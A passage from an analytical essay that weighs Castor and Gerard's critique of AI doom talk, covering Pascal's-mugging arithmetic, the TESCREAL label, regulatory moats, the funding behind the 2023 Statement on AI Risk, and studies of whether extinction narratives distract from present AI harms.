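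The argument multiplies the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them. Suppose a donation has one chance in 10^30 of saving Gerard's 10^54 people. That is like winning a one-in-a-billion lottery three times running and then a thousand-to-one bet. The expected number of lives saved is

10^54 × 10^−30 = 10^24.

By this calculation, the donation is worth over a hundred trillion times as much as a guarantee of saving all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

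Bostrom made a similar calculation, which Torres quotes in Truthdig. He assumed a 1% chance that 10^52 digital lives could exist, and valued cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives, or 10^20. His inputs actually give 10^30, ten billion times more. A method that leads to the same conclusion despite an error that large is a poor guide to any real decision.

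Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth giving up your wallet. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers generally regard such arguments as paradoxes to escape, and often try to refute them. Members of the movement speak of "getting off the crazy train" before the reasoning leads to monstrous conclusions. Brennan admits that they have trouble giving a principled reason for stopping where they do, which gives Gerard's mockery some basis.

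It misses a simpler argument for worrying about AI, which needs no future people at all. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million.

Lowering that risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation. At a 1% risk, the expected toll is still 80 million. At one in a billion it is eight, and a sceptic could reasonably choose to work on malaria instead. The argument therefore depends on the probability, which arithmetic about distant galaxies can't establish. Brennan notes that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that no significant number of them are basing their careers on a one-in-a-billion chance.

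Longtermism still changes how much weight extinction gets. Torres objects that longtermists would see the trillions of people never born as the worst part of an AI catastrophe, and that this view could excuse neglecting or harming people now. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, avoid them. And most people already care somewhat about those not yet born. Otherwise they would see little reason to pay more for petrol to protect an island from the sea a century from now.

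### TESCREAL

Gerard cites Torres, whom he calls a "recovering ex-EA", for a list of odd organisations that took FTX money. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the name TESCREAL for the larger pattern they saw. Neither *Ineffective altruism* nor the first joint essay uses the name.

The T in TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, the hope that technology will give people new powers and much longer lives. Extropianism was the organised form of that hope in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to set off a burst of progress too fast for us to follow, and cosmists hope to merge with technology and spread through space. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

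In their April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system that would surpass existing ones in every respect, as an unquestioned goal. They trace much of the motive to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the old prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue, in an abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system built for a specific job but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. This engineering argument holds regardless of the history of eugenics, and Yudkowsky would probably agree with it.

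They treat the seven as one bundle because each grew out of earlier ones and many of the same people are involved. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres describes the fight between people who fear AI and those who want to speed it up as a family dispute among relatives "who share most everything else".

Critics object that the label merges people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said of the label, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." Brennan grants that they share assumptions an outsider would find strange, just as a medieval peasant would see how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But a person can fear AI without wanting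 to live forever or colonise space.

Torres has replied that the term does not cover everyone who identifies with one of the movements in the acronym, and that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animals are not TESCREALists. This partly answers the objection, but Torres has not used the word consistently. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" part of it. The second definition could include someone who donates to malaria charities and enjoys reading LessWrong.

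In support of the eugenics charge, Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. A critic in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) answers that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so a link to it is too common to discredit anyone by itself. More recent writing is better evidence. Bostrom once sent a racist email to an extropian mailing list. He later apologised for a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw his claim about race and intelligence. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, by a historian of the ancient world, says that Bostrom, Scott Alexander and the essayist Gwern have all endorsed theories of a racial hierarchy of IQ at some time, but it also finds much criticism of these circles hyperbolic and partly unverified. Gerard's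 milder charge, that the subculture is "a little too tolerant" of scientific racists, therefore has some support, though the evidence mostly concerns rationalists and much less the donors who fund mosquito nets.

Gerard and Torres both dislike the movement's rich patrons, its eugenicists and its calculations about simulated people, but they disagree about how dangerous the movement is. Gerard mostly sees cranks who diverted money from sensible charities. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres calls the ideology a threat as serious as nuclear war, because some of its believers would welcome machines that replace humans and companies are trying to build such machines. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, a position closer to Yudkowsky's than to Gerard's.

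## The claim that talk of doom serves the industry

Castor and Gerard also argue that fear of AI doom benefits the companies that build AI. In the June 2023 essay, they portray Altman as boasting that his work is cool enough to destroy humanity, so everyone had better give him "a pile of money and a regulatory moat around his business". A regulatory moat is a set of rules that protects established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. Castor and Gerard add that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do. A company could benefit in one of these ways but not the others, so the claims about advertising, the moat and distraction each need their own evidence.

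### Danger as advertising

The September 2023 essay opens with a joke by Chris Martin, who imagines Ronald McDonald preparing a bunker in case his next burger is delicious enough to bring down society. The point is that a product said to threaten humanity sounds powerful, which attracts investors.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that warnings of doom attracted investment in AI. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the dates fit their explanation. Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the first of that spring's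 open letters about AI.

Castor and Gerard do not name an investor who invested because of the warnings. In June they could not tell whether venture capitalists believed the apocalyptic pitch. In September they attributed the boom to a broader belief that AI would change the world. A company can encourage that belief without mentioning extinction, as Meta did. Meta was building large models of its own, but its executives did not sign the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, complained that speculation about the future was drawing attention away from present problems.

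OpenAI has not always wanted to look dangerous. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. But a company might still welcome vague talk about how powerful its future AI will be while hiding a specific fault in a current product.

The claim that talk of doom advertises AI is stronger for an earlier and much smaller audience. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that people who warned about AI helped start the companies they now fear. Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a major rationalist donor, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference and co-founded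 OpenAI months later. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists let the heads of AI companies speak and recruit at their conferences.

In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether a campaign about powerful AI might inspire people to build it. He writes that both found this entirely plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the risk. Likewise, he expects that if campaigners' lobbying convinces the US government that AI is the key to the future, the government will develop it for the military.

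Landau-Taylor is an outside critic who sees no reason to expect AGI soon and thinks delay would achieve nothing. His history supports Castor and Gerard's claim about the effect of talk of dangerous AI, which attracted money and talent, but not their claim about the motive. The people who gave the warnings got the opposite of what they wanted, and some have said they regret it. Landau-Taylor also overstates their influence when he asks who has done more to speed up AI. Google's engineers published the transformer design in 2017, and other companies would probably have built on it even if nobody had feared the result.

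The warnings are also older than the companies. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the 2023 debate, traces them to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1950s. So AI companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, though they can still use it in their marketing.

### Altman and the regulatory moat

Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Castor and Gerard write that he called OpenAI's system a risk to the continued existence of the human race and asked Congress to license large providers. He did ask for licences, but it was Senator Richard Blumenthal who spoke of humanity's continued existence, quoting something Altman had written in 2015. At the hearing, Altman spoke more vaguely of significant harm to the world.

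Castor and Gerard contrast this with Altman's threat that same month to pull OpenAI out of the EU if he disliked its planned AI law. In their view, he welcomed rules about an imaginary danger but resisted rules about what AI companies were actually doing. They leave out that he withdrew the threat within days. Their view gained support later in June, when Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the law's high-risk category.

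A regulatory moat works because some costs are the same for every company. Suppose a licence requires $10 million of testing and legal work. A company with revenue of $1 billion spends 1% of it on the licence, while a startup with revenue of $20 million spends half. If the rule covers only the largest developers, the startup pays nothing until it grows big enough to compete with them. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies. Someone building a moat would say the same, so the companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence.

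Most of these companies have fought such bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues note that he did so partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the largest developers. If these companies had spread fear to obtain such rules, they would be unlikely to have spent money to stop them.

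People who warn about AI have often opposed the industry. In 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's change to a for-profit structure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

Anthropic fits the moat theory better than OpenAI does. It talks about catastrophic risk more than most of its rivals, it endorsed California's next AI safety law in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to capture regulators, much as Castor and Gerard had accused Altman. But the California law is a poor moat because its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic.

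### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explain in *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry.

Castor and Gerard suspect that such a short text hides many assumptions. It let people sign for different reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier, as they tell it, signed and then defended a milder statement than the one he had signed. But they focus on the funding. They write that the Center gets about 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also founded the software company Asana, which they say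 Altman largely funded. They conclude that the statement comes from "the same small group of tech funders".

The 90% figure is somewhat too high for 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 that November. The Center's total revenue for the year was $6,660,060, according to Cause IQ, which compiles non-profits' tax filings. The grant was 77% of that revenue.

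Donations from FTX complicate this calculation. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the exchange sent the Center at least $6.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy and FTX together gave more than the Center's reported revenue, so the Center cannot have counted all of their money as income that year. If we include everything that reached the Center, Open Philanthropy's share falls to at most 44%, but the two donors together account for nearly 90% or more. The figure therefore works better as an estimate of the Center's dependence on effective altruist money.

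Open Philanthropy also recommended grants of $1,433,000 and $4,025,729 to the Center for AI Safety before the essay appeared, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, both from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Four months after the essay, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes a final grant of $1,866,559, enough to run the Center for about a year.

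Castor and Gerard could have found closer ties to the AI companies than Asana. According to Landau-Taylor, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic and signed the statement. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since acknowledged that many policy groups need a more diverse set of funders because a group's backers affect its influence.

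These ties show who paid the organisers, but not why hundreds of people agreed with them. Of the 50 people the Center lists most prominently, 20 worked at companies building AI, including Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the others are academics. Some of them may have hoped for grants or attention, and a few had ties to the industry. Hinton had just left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

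The conclusion is clearly wrong for several of the other signatories. Bill McKibben is one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, Alan Robock is a climate scientist, Angela Kane was the United Nations' chief official for disarmament, and Laurence Tribe is a scholar of constitutional law. None of them had an obvious business reason to sign. McKibben's and Robock's signatures are particularly hard to reconcile with Castor and Gerard's claim that the promoters of AI doom want an excuse to ignore climate change.

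### What extinction might crowd out

Castor and Gerard say the tech funders want people to worry about science fiction and not about "the socially damaging effects of their AI-based businesses". Their examples include union-busting, unpaid use of artists' work and, in September, data centres' carbon emissions and water use. Nature made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant,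 the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to sound like the New York Times.

Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the first and third experiments, the extinction stories raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The closest result to distraction was in the second experiment, where readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Whichever stories they read, people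 thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence about what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. But participants can rate both sorts of harm highly, while a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. We also can't infer from people's concern about AI's own harms whether talk of extinction draws attention away from climate change.

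Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked at institutions. He works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, despite months of publicity about extinction. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four round tables on risk related to existential risk.

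Grunewald also compared Google searches. In his model, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He acknowledges that the model leaves out other likely causes. Searches about copyright rose overall, but copyright is the only complaint in the June essay for which he found a hint that existential risk drew attention away.

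By July 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and recruiting people to work against rogue AI, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). By comparison, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms that November. But the larger sum was a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and Moskovitz and Tuna might have spent it on more mosquito nets instead.

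Grunewald came to think the argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about. On water use, for example, Castor and Gerard wrote that ChatGPT used about half a litre per conversation. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, cites figures from one dry county in Arizona, where data centres used 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. Weiss-Blatt is as hostile to doom talk as Castor and Gerard are, but would disagree with them about what it distracts us from.

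Executives can also use the distraction argument to serve their own interests. Clegg made it for Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has made it too. Anyone who doubts Altman's warnings because of his interests has the same reason to doubt Clegg's reassurance.

Grunewald, like Swoboda and colleagues, was answering Nature, Gebru and others who had made the general claim. Neither response addresses Pivot to AI by name. The rationalists who have criticised Gerard by name wrote mainly about his Wikipedia edits. But readers answered the June essay in its comments. One argued that Castor and Gerard's warnings about fake news had the same flaw as the warnings of doom, since people could already spread lies and launch missiles without AI.

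### Sincere believers and a taunt

Castor and Gerard call Yudkowsky sincere and the promotion of AI doom a grift, and both can be true. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they believed in the laws and the bootleggers because they gained customers when the shops closed. Yudkowsky could likewise supply a sincere argument that Altman uses for profit, without any agreement between them. But a company's gains from fear of AI do not show whether AI is safe.

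Believers and companies also come into conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* notes that two board members had deep ties to effective altruism, and that the firing derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman soon returned and both members left the board. The board's reasons were unclear, so the firing is weak evidence that fear of extinction drove the decision, but it is better evidence that the effective altruists on the board were not there to protect the company's value.

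In their June essay, Castor and Gerard taunt Altman's audience for not taking him at his word and shutting down OpenAI immediately. They argue that if he really thought his product might kill everyone, he would stop making it. Altman could reply that someone more careless would then build it first. That reply is coherent, but it would suit anyone who wanted to build AI, so it does little to prove he means what he says. Castor and Gerard's evidence that he is insincere is mixed. They say his insincerity shows in a tweet that describes AI as software nobody quite knows how to build yet. But they also report that in 2016, years before he had a chatbot to sell, he bragged of keeping guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters that included an AI "that attacks us".

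The taunt does not work against Yudkowsky, who asked for almost exactly this in his Time article, with the same rule for every other company. It also does not work against Stop AI, a small protest group whose slogans include "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" and whose members faced trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. According to Weiss-Blatt, the group lacks the rich donors who support much of the movement, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after one of Stop AI's founders allegedly threatened staff.
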